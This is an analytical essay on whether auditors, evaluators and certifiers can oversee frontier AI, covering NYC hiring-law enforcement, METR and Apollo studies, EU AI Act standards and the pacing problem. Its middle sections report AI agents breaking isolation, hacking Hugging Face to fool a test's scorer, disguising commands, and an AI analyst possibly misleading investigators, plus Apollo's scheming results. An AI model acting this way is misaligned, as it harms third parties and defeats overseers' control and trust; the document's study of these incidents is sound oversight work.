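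The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to tell them apart. In a December 2025 review, the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and found its compliance checks inaccurate, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. City officials had looked at 32 companies and flagged one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's guide for employers. The auditors also made 12 test calls about hiring software, and the city routed only three correctly.

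Officials found one problem at the companies they examined, while other auditors found 17 at the same companies. More legal power would not have closed this gap, because the officials had already examined those companies. Complaints could not make up for what they missed either, since many applicants don't know that software has screened them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

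An audit law for frontier AI would avoid part of this trouble because there are only a few developers and they are well known. But officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit, and a claim about what a model cannot do is far harder to check than a ratio of selection rates.

### What specialist evaluators can do

METR and Apollo Research have the technical skills that accounting firms lack. Apollo specialises in studying scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from people. In its best-known experiment, from December 2024, Apollo gave six models a goal and placed them in situations where deceiving their overseers would help them reach it. Five of the six schemed in at least one situation. Such a test needs researchers who can invent a convincing situation and read the model's reasoning closely. The test shows that a model can scheme when deception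 would help it reach its goal, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

METR began by measuring what AI agents can do and has moved towards assessing whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR considered whether the agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly resistant to security measures and monitoring. It expected the rogue deployments that agents could start to become substantially more resistant within months.

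The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) focuses on how much auditors should see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by its founder, Miles Brundage, proposes four assurance levels. At the lowest level, an audit typically takes a few weeks and covers one AI system. The auditor can run several versions of the model with different settings and see limited internal information. At the second level, an audit takes months and also covers the company's wider practices. The auditor gets deeper technical access, reads internal documents such as the company's full safety arguments, interviews staff in several departments and monitors some activity continuously. At the highest level, the auditor fully understands the company's systems, chips and management, checks continuously for active attempts to deceive, and can offer the certainty an international treaty would require.

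With the scale, readers could judge how much confidence an audit deserves, which they cannot do from the word "audited" alone. Current practice is far from the top of the scale. METR's study of four companies had some features of the second level, but the companies took part voluntarily and could leave at any time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found they could leave messages in a system that supplied them with software packages. Hundreds of agents then worked together to break into Hugging Face.

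OpenAI was slow to link the intrusion to its own agents. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal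 model that had done most of the hacking. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked and how to fool it. Early accounts had wrongly described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, but they mistakenly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases of this that the investigators found were small and obvious trials. The investigators also found that between three and six agents had briefly considered warning a human, but that none had done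 so.

An outsider working alone could not have established most of this. Hugging Face could study its own servers, and its late-July report included lines of code and other evidence from them. But the message board and the agents' reasoning were inside OpenAI. Without them, an investigator could have described the break-in but not explained how the agents organised it or why.

Access to OpenAI's records was not enough either. The company first supplied about 285 transcripts. To check how complete this set was, the investigators tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team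 already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators could identify the probable author of all but one. They found the faked commands only in this fuller set. If they had trusted the first set, OpenAI might not have noticed how much was missing.

The weakest part of the investigation was its reliance on AI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the team gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had taken part in the incident and accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity (Greenblatt, 2026). It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often described the agents' conduct too charitably. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no specific case of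 Sol lying, but could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the team.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions and to events up to 13 July, so the team could not examine the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. METR could study the agents' motives but not how the behaviour had arisen in training, although it had just called for investigators of such incidents to focus on both, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

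### Access, money and staff

After *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that nobody in any other industry would call it independent. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report and could decline to invite METR back. The reader praised the investigators' work but wanted them to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that American plane crash investigators have.

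METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report disclosed. But it acknowledged that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions. The agreements for its earlier study of four companies created similar pressures. Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, and METR objected only to fairly important redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided comparisons that would make one company look worse than another. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

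METR takes no payment from developers for these assessments, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI also raised the team's usage rate limit tenfold and switched off the cybersecurity filters that had at first obstructed its analysis. The investigators could not have handled so much material in six days without this help.

Clients pay financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient, but a listed company cannot legally go without an audit. Developers don't pay METR, but they can end its access at any time. METR's account of its compromises suggests that depending on developers for access is a more serious problem than depending on them for fees, at least for now.

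Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. Mikita Balesni, for example, co-wrote Apollo's 2024 study of scheming and later worked at OpenAI. Such moves help the two sides talk and give developers staff who understand what evaluators need, but they also add to the risk of capture.

In October 2026 those conversations became the subject of a public dispute. OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated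 with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter from the three researchers, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers urged the company to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors, and warned that what it had said about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

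The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss somebody who mishandles secrets, and evaluators handle a lot of confidential material. OpenAI did not block all criticism, since later that month METR published a review that found gaps in how the company monitors its internal agents.

The dismissals could still make evaluators' work harder. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled its data. British company law lets financial auditors demand explanations from any employee of a company they audit, but METR had no such right and depended on people who were willing to talk. If OpenAI's staff are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, their safest choice is to say less, even if the company was right to fire their colleagues.

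## Can engineering and certification firms transfer their safety expertise to AI?

Certification firms were inspecting other companies' machines long before anyone evaluated AI models. In 1866, after a boiler explosion in Mannheim, local boiler owners founded the first of the associations that became the TÜV companies and paid its engineers to examine their boilers regularly. The firms now test many other products, for example by pelting solar panels with hailstones and driving over the charging cables of electric cars (Jürgens, 2026, *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will*). Their engineers are good at imagining how a machine could hurt somebody and at deciding what evidence would show that it probably won't. Parts of that method work for AI, but other parts need data that nobody has.

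### How engineers decide that a boiler is safe enough

Engineers designing a plant that heats a town with large boilers begin with a hazard analysis. They go through the design pipe by pipe and ask what would happen if there were more pressure than intended, less water or no flow. They find that a boiler could burst, so they add a shutdown system that is separate from the burner's controller and cuts off the fuel when the pressure gets too high.

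They then work out how reliable the shutdown system has to be. Suppose the plant's owner and its regulator will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years, and the controller lets the pressure become dangerous once in ten years. The shutdown system may then fail at most 1 in 500 of those times. IEC 61508, the main international standard for such systems, has four safety integrity levels, and this failure rate falls into level 2, which runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

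To check whether a design reaches that level, engineers use the failure rates of its components:

chance of failure when needed ≈ rate of dangerous failures × time between tests ÷ 2

We divide by two because a hidden fault will, on average, have appeared halfway between two tests. If a fuel valve sticks open four times in ten million hours and the operator tests it once a year (every 8,760 hours), it will fail about 1 in 570 times that the plant needs it. If we ignore the other components, the valve is just good enough.

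A second valve helps, but some faults can disable both valves. If the valves failed independently, both would be stuck on only about 1 occasion in 240,000. If 5 per cent of faults affect both, because of dirty fuel or a careless mechanic, the figure is nearer 1 in 11,000. Engineers therefore work hard to find these shared causes.

All these calculations depend on records. Since the early 1980s, for example, oil companies have pooled the failure histories of their offshore equipment in a database called OREDA.

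The last step is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim, such as "this boiler will burst less than once in 5,000 years", into smaller claims until each one rests on a test, a calculation or an inspection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and the owners of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Engineers are supposed to keep each safety case up to date for as long as the system is in use.

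A safety case can also miss a fatal fault. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, and a second firm, QinetiQ, had advised on it. The official review found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork instead of using it to look for faults.

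### The same boiler with an AI agent at the controls

Now suppose the owner replaces the controller with an AI agent built on a frontier model. The agent reads the sensors, adjusts the burners, orders maintenance and writes to the staff.

| Step | What still works | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The boiler can still hurt people in the same ways | A complete list of what the agent might do |
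| Integrity level | The calculation for the shutdown system | How often the agent will cause dangerous pressure |
| Failure rates | The records for valves and sensors | Comparable records for AI agents |
| Backup | A second valve | A second model that is known not to share the first one's mistakes |
| Safety case | The structure of claims and evidence | Good evidence for any claim about the agent's own behaviour |

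Hazard analysis transfers best to AI, especially in a newer form called STPA, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Instead of looking for broken parts, engineers ask what would happen if a controller gave a command at the wrong moment, failed to give it, or kept it up for too long. This suits an AI agent, which can cause an accident without any component failing. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to frontier models. But a conventional burner controller can only turn the burner up or down, whereas an agent in its place could also postpone a valve's annual test or tell the night shift that an alarm was false. Engineers can go through the agent's possible commands one at a time only if they first limit the tools it can use.

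The missing error rate is a bigger problem. In the example, the controller made the pressure dangerous once in ten years, and the shutdown system limited bursts to about one every 5,700 years. If the agent made the pressure dangerous once a year, the same shutdown system would allow a burst about every 570 years, nearly nine times the tolerable rate. Engineers who assumed the controller's error rate would underestimate the risk even if their arithmetic was correct.

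The firms could try to measure the agent's error rate by running it. If dangerous errors happen at random at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in a period T is e^(−rT), which drops to 5 per cent when rT is about 3. To be 95 per cent confident that the agent averages less than one dangerous error in ten years, testers would therefore need about 30 years of operation without one. A hundred simulated plants could provide that in under four months. If the agent also had to do the shutdown system's job, at integrity level 2, it would need to average less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The test would then take about 340 years, or more than three years on the hundred simulated plants.

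Even the four-month test assumes that the developer keeps the same model throughout and that the agent behaves the same in a simulation as in a real plant.

Conventional software raised a milder version of this problem. A program doesn't wear out, so engineers following IEC 61508 don't give it a failure rate. Instead, they use stricter methods to specify, write and review the code when the required integrity level is higher. These methods depend on a specification and on code that people can read, and a frontier model has neither.

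The most convincing safety case for the plant would therefore depend on the agent as little as possible. Its main claim would be that the shutdown system works whatever the agent does, which a TÜV engineer can check today by examining valves and wiring. The engineer would have to be stricter about separating the shutdown system from the agent, because an agent, unlike an ordinary controller, may look for ways around a barrier. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they found a channel between supposedly isolated machines. A shutdown system with its own sensors and no network connection would be much harder for an agent to reach.

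This works for boilers because turning off the fuel is usually safe. It works less well where stopping is dangerous, such as when a boiler heats a hospital in winter. Most uses of frontier AI have no equivalent of the fuel valve, and nobody can fit one to a model that gives a stranger advice about pathogens.

### What the certifiers have built so far

UL and DNV have extended their older methods to systems that contain AI. In 2020 UL's standards organisation published UL 4600, a standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. A company that follows it must write a safety case and have an independent assessor examine it, but the standard doesn't prescribe particular road tests or set a minimum score. In 2023 DNV published a recommended practice for assuring industrial systems that include AI. It also relies on collecting evidence for claims about a system in a particular use.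 Both documents are serious attempts to assure products that have no complete specification, but they leave the hardest judgement, whether the evidence is good enough, to assessors who have few past cases to learn from.

The TÜV companies offer AI assessments that vary in depth. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) lists public requirements for an AI seal, under which a company must monitor its system in operation, log important events, and define how it develops and tests the system. A company could meet these requirements with a mediocre product, just as it could pass a management-system audit with one. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) went further and worked with Johannes Kepler University Linz and a software research centre on a catalogue of criteria, some of which concern how well a machine-learning system performs. TÜV Rheinland's *KI-Systeme effektiv absichern* (2025) advertises penetration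 tests, in which security specialists attack a company's chatbot or assistant to find its weaknesses. These descriptions come from the companies, and no outside study seems to have checked whether products with a TÜV mark for AI cause fewer problems than others.

Independent reporting suggests that the basic criteria for trusting an AI are still unsettled. Several TÜV companies jointly own the TÜV AI.Lab, which develops test methods for them. Jürgens wrote in June 2026 that the lab still had to work out how to tell whether an AI deserves trust.

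The companies' own association, TÜV-Verband, has implied that they cannot yet test frontier models themselves. In September 2026 it called for compulsory tests of the most capable models before release, by public authorities or by independent testing organisations acting for them. *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, its later white paper with the AI.Lab, asks for Germany and Europe to build up their own ability to test such models, which they would hardly need to do if the TÜV companies already had it. Under the proposal, testing organisations would contribute their knowledge of particular industries when a model goes into a factory or a power grid. That is a sensible description of what they know. The association also has a commercial interest in the proposal, since its members would do much of the work.

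Certifiers' record on older products is also a reason for caution. TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for breast implants made by the French company PIP, which secretly filled many of them with industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants by the time French officials stopped their sale in 2010. TÜV Rheinland had examined the company's quality system and design documents, and said that PIP had deceived it. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the rules then in force did not generally require notified bodies to test devices or make surprise visits unless they had evidence that something was wrong. The inspectors had the expertise to recognise the wrong silicone, but they had been looking at paperwork that PIP had prepared for them.

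### From the law to the inspector

EU product law divides the work of setting and checking requirements among several institutions. Legislators write the requirements in general terms. The AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk AI system to be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, but doesn't specify how accurate. The Commission then asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards that turn these terms into requirements an engineer can check. Committees made up largely of industry experts write the standards. A standard becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a product which meets the standard also meets the corresponding legal requirement.

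In many cases the manufacturer can then show by itself that its product conforms, but in others it needs a notified body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, introduces codes that describe what each notified body is competent to assess. One set of codes covers types of product, another covers systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, and a third covers the underlying AI technology. A notified body that specialises in lifts will therefore have to show separately that it understands the kind of AI inside them.

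A system like the AI-controlled boiler can easily miss this last check. National Law Review lists critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of heating, among the uses that the Act treats as high-risk in their own right. Within that group, only biometric systems currently need a notified body, so the maker of the boiler agent would assess its own product. The maker might first argue that the agent isn't high-risk, because under the amended law an AI system that merely optimises performance doesn't have a safety function. But the law also covers components whose failure would endanger people, and the maker would struggle to deny that an agent controlling a burner is one of them.

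Frontier models are outside this chain. The AI Office supervises them directly, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to a code of practice instead, which doesn't give them the same legal presumption.

### Why the high-risk rules are late

The chain works only if each link is ready before the next one depends on it. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026.

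| Date | What happened or should happen |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI |
| April 2025 | They miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the second deadline, and member states are due to have named their national authorities |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes a delay |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending law takes effect, six days before most high-risk rules would have applied |
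| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months late |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products, a year late |

The first standard to appear covered quality management, the part that certifiers already understood best. The others were still unfinished almost three and a half years after the request.

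Assessors were missing as well. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline. Germany's upper house did not clear the necessary law until July 2026. In Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), a reprinted press release, the TÜV association urges the government to quickly set up a procedure for designating notified bodies. Only a national authority can designate these bodies, without which some manufacturers could not legally have sold their products.

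The EU faced a similar problem after it tightened its medical device rules in 2017 and required every notified body to apply again under stricter conditions. Too few qualified in time, so in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, several years later than planned. For AI, it has let existing notified bodies for certain products assess high-risk systems, under conditions, for 18 months from July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the product rules apply, so these firms will still need a proper designation to do most of the work.

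Industry groups mostly regard the delay as unavoidable. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) argues that companies could not realistically comply without standards, guidance or working authorities. KI Bundesverband's *Statement of the German AI Association on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the wider package a necessary correction to burdens on smaller firms. Both that association and BDI, the federation of German industry, objected to an earlier plan under which the Commission would have triggered the compliance deadline once the standards were ready. They said companies could not plan around such a date, and the final law sets fixed dates. Some critics wanted more than a delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a legal commentary, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and the changes mostly cosmetic, and thinks Brussels has only postponed the problem.

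Civil-rights groups such as the network European Digital Rights opposed the package. In their view, it harms people whom an algorithm turns down for a job or a loan, since they must now wait longer for protection. Their objection is stronger because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The delay therefore also gives companies 16 more months to launch systems that may stay exempt for years.

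The two readings are compatible. The standards were missing, so inspectors enforcing the rules in August 2026 would have had to judge systems without agreed criteria. But the fixed dates don't ensure that the standards or the inspectors will be ready in 2027, and a second postponement would be easier to defend than the first. Pressure for exemptions also continues. On 3 December 2026, TÜV-Verband criticised plans in the European Parliament to exempt medical devices from parts of the AI Act.

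### Volkswagen's software unit

Certifiers have only begun learning about AI, so it is too early to tell from their record how it will turn out. Volkswagen, one of the world's largest engineering companies, is further along with a comparable change. It had to learn to build cars around software.

A traditional car contains dozens of small computers, each controlling a few functions such as the windows or the brakes. Suppliers deliver most of these computers with their own software installed. In 2019 a Volkswagen contained up to 70 of them, with software from some 200 suppliers. Tesla and other newcomers used a few powerful computers and wrote most of the software themselves, so they could improve a car after selling it. This was close to a textbook architectural innovation, because the brakes and windows stayed much the same while the connections between them changed.

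Volkswagen recognised the change, much as GCA recognised the threat from Nikon. In 2020 it brought its programmers together in a new unit, later named Cariad, to write a single operating system for all the group's brands and raise the share of software it developed in-house from under 10 per cent to at least 60 per cent by 2025. The unit soon had thousands of employees.

Cariad had to finish software for cars that were nearly ready while designing the new system for later ones, and the brands disagreed about what they needed. The electric Porsche Macan, planned for 2023, arrived in 2024, and software problems also delayed an Audi built on the same platform. The group's chief executive, Herbert Diess, lost his job in 2022, partly because of Cariad, and most of the unit's top managers were replaced the next year. Cariad's operating loss was about €2.1 billion in 2022 and about €2.4 billion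 in each of the following two years.

In 2024 Volkswagen formed a joint venture with Rivian, a much smaller American maker of electric cars that had designed its electronics from scratch. Volkswagen agreed to invest up to $5.8 billion in the venture and in Rivian itself, and planned to use the resulting system in its own cars from 2027. It had already made a similar agreement in China with the carmaker Xpeng.

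Cariad clearly had enough money and staff. But it inherited the brands' habits and supplier contracts, while Rivian had none to work around. Bad management also explains some of the failure, though nobody can say how much. The Rivian deal doesn't complete the job either, because Volkswagen's engineers still have to fit the new system into cars they design. Intertype's alliance with Kodak went wrong at that same step.

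A certifier could not afford to learn this way. Cariad lost €6.9 billion over those three years, roughly twice the annual revenue of TÜV SÜD, one of the largest TÜV companies. Certifiers, like regulators, also get less warning of their mistakes than manufacturers do.

### What carries over, and what they must learn

Certification engineers' habit of demanding evidence for each claim transfers to AI almost unchanged. A good engineer asks which version of a product was tested, under what conditions and by whom, and doesn't accept the manufacturer's confidence as evidence. Asking the same questions would often improve AI developers' own safety reports. But the Nimrod and PIP cases show that certifiers can slip into merely collecting documents, and those that can't run their own tests on a model will be especially likely to do so.

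Learning from incidents can also be applied to AI, though the data must come from elsewhere. OREDA is useful because it records how long each piece of equipment ran as well as how often it failed. Public lists of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports and don't record how much people used each system without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Certifiers know how to run a scheme like OREDA, but they would need developers and operators to report failures, hours of use, and which version of the model was running.

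Third, these firms bring accountability. A named engineer signs a boiler's inspection report, the firm can lose its designation, and injured people can sue it, as women with PIP breast implants did. But liability makes a firm careful only if a court can tell what a competent assessor would have noticed, and frontier AI has no settled assessment practice to compare with.

Certifiers mostly need to learn the skills of specialist evaluators, such as drawing out a model's abilities and noticing when it has recognised a test. They also have to get used to a product that may work against its safeguards, a problem more familiar to their penetration testers than to their boiler inspectors.

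Certifiers can already do much of the work of assessing an AI agent in a factory or heating plant, because they can check the barriers around it without fully understanding the agent. With a general-purpose model on its own, they have little to assess except its behaviour, and AI evaluators are much better at assessing behaviour than they are.

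## Can overseers learn as fast as AI changes?

A regulator or certifier that learns to judge today's models will still be behind if developers change how they build models in the meantime. Every overseer learns about a new technique after somebody has invented it, so nobody could disprove the claim, as it is often stated, that oversight is structurally behind and must lag however hard overseers try.

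The claim that overseers can't keep up with AI is testable only if it compares their delay with the pace of change. The delay starts when developers change how they build or use AI, and ends when an overseer can test for the change, judge the result and act. Oversight is structurally behind if this delay is usually longer than the time between such changes, and if more staff and experience don't shorten it.

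### The pacing problem

Legal scholars called this worry the pacing problem long before frontier AI. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued that biotechnology, computing and other fields were accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some technologies fall under obsolete rules and others escape meaningful oversight.

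One of his examples concerns ozone pollution. The US Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to the air-quality standard then in force and did not provide for a new one, although the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Enforcing the old duties under a new standard would have been absurd. The EU's legislators avoided this mistake by letting the Commission amend the AI Act's compute threshold, but that helps only if the Commission uses the power.

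Andrew Askland, who wrote the book's introduction, thinks it would be imprudent for the law to wait until a technology is nearly ready for the public. He thinks people who follow a technology from the beginning learn it more easily and still have a chance to influence its design before other systems depend on it. Cohen and Levinthal had made much the same point about companies that stop investing in a fast-moving field.

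Marchant supported his case with growth curves such as Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power. These curves show how fast a technology improves, but they don't show how fast an overseer's knowledge goes out of date. Computers became thousands of times more powerful over a few decades, yet an inspector who checked them for electric shock hazards had to relearn very little.

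The pacing problem is mainly about law, and law and expertise can fall behind technology independently. An agency may understand a new technique for years before legislators let it act on that knowledge. It may also gain legal powers before it has the staff to use them, as the EU's AI Office did.

### Collingridge's dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge of Aston University, describes a related difficulty, now known as Collingridge's dilemma. According to his summary, quoted in Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma*, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and once the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. By then, society lacks the power to control the technology because businesses, habits and other technologies have come to depend on it.

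Collingridge believed this dilemma could be softened, so that expertise would not always arrive too late to matter. He looked for ways to keep a technology controllable, chiefly by favouring decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling use his work to ask how innovators could be more accountable, which would be pointless if control were impossible.

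The dilemma applies poorly to individual AI models, because developers replace them within months. Each new model gives overseers another chance to ask for a better test, and in June 2026 the American government showed it could force a model off the market three days after release. The dilemma applies better to organisations' dependence on models. Once a hospital or software company has reorganised its work around AI agents, withdrawing them becomes much more disruptive. Overseers who learn slowly may therefore get many chances to correct how developers test their models, but far fewer to change how much everyone else relies on them.

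### A simple model of an overseer's expertise

A little arithmetic shows why hiring may not be enough. The numbers below are an illustration and do not describe any real agency. Suppose we measure expertise in expert-equivalents, where one unit is the useful knowledge of one fully up-to-date specialist. Then:

next year's expertise = E(1 − q)(1 − d) + h

E is this year's expertise, q is the share of staff who leave during the year, d is the share of knowledge that goes out of date, and h is the number of new hires. Suppose an agency has 100 expert-equivalents and hires 20 people a year (h = 20), while a fifth of its staff leave (q = 0.2) and 30 per cent of its knowledge goes out of date (d = 0.3). It would have 80 expert-equivalents after the departures and 56 after the loss of outdated knowledge. The new hires would bring the total to 76, so the agency's expertise would shrink despite steady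 recruitment.

The decline stops when a year's losses equal a year's hires:

ceiling = h ÷ (1 − (1 − q)(1 − d))

With these values the ceiling is 20 ÷ 0.44, or about 45. If only a tenth of knowledge went out of date each year, the ceiling would be 20 ÷ 0.28, or about 71. An agency that starts with no expertise rises towards the same ceiling. The table shows two such agencies, on the assumption that the need for expertise starts at 30 and grows by 20 per cent a year.

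| Year | Expertise needed | Expertise if 30% goes out of date each year | Expertise if 10% goes out of date each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 36 | 31 | 34 |
| 3 | 43 | 37 | 45 |
| 4 | 52 | 41 | 52 |
| 5 | 62 | 43 | 58 |
| 10 | 155 | 45 | 69 |

The agency whose knowledge lasts longer catches up in the third year but falls behind again in the fifth, and the other never catches up. If an agency hires at a steady rate, its expertise eventually stops growing, so the gap keeps widening as long as the need grows. To keep up indefinitely, the agency would have to increase its hiring by the same 20 per cent every year.

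Other changes would raise the ceiling but not remove it. If nobody ever left, it would rise from 45 to 67, slightly less than if the agency cut the loss of outdated knowledge from 30 per cent to 10. Doubling the number of hires instead would raise it from 45 to 91.

The model assumes that experts are interchangeable, that new hires are fully useful from their first day, and that outdated knowledge is worth nothing. At Kasper, outdated knowledge was actively harmful because it led engineers to the wrong conclusion. The main limitation is that nobody has measured d for the people who oversee AI, and it surely varies with the kind of knowledge. A tester's understanding of how to design a fair experiment may last a whole career, while a list of one model's weaknesses may be useless in six months. The share of staff who leave is easier to estimate. If an institute filled all its posts with two-year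 appointments and renewed none of them, about half its staff would leave each year.

### How fast is AI changing?

The most widely used single measure of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this was higher than an earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

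A single score hides differences that matter to an overseer. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead earlier in the year, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that it scored 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. Somebody worried about hacking would care more about the software score. Points on the index also don't translate into a value for d, because a model could gain ten points and leave every existing test valid, or gain one point and learn to recognise the tests.

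Progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks that a team spent at the company examining benchmark results, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

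That estimate depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding models from other developers reduced the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. The estimate is therefore good evidence that progress at Anthropic has not slowed, but weaker evidence that its pace has doubled.

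Anthropic estimates that its model, Claude, led about 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means that the model does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken them over.

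Generous rating probably doesn't explain all of the jump from 1 to 26 per cent, but the company and its model were both judging themselves. The figure also measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. A developer could hand half its tasks to AI and gain little speed if people still had to check everything.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added later. The Act took effect in August 2024, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce those added rules only in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. This was an important change in how developers build models, and the AI Office could not have penalised anyone for handling it badly until nearly two years later.

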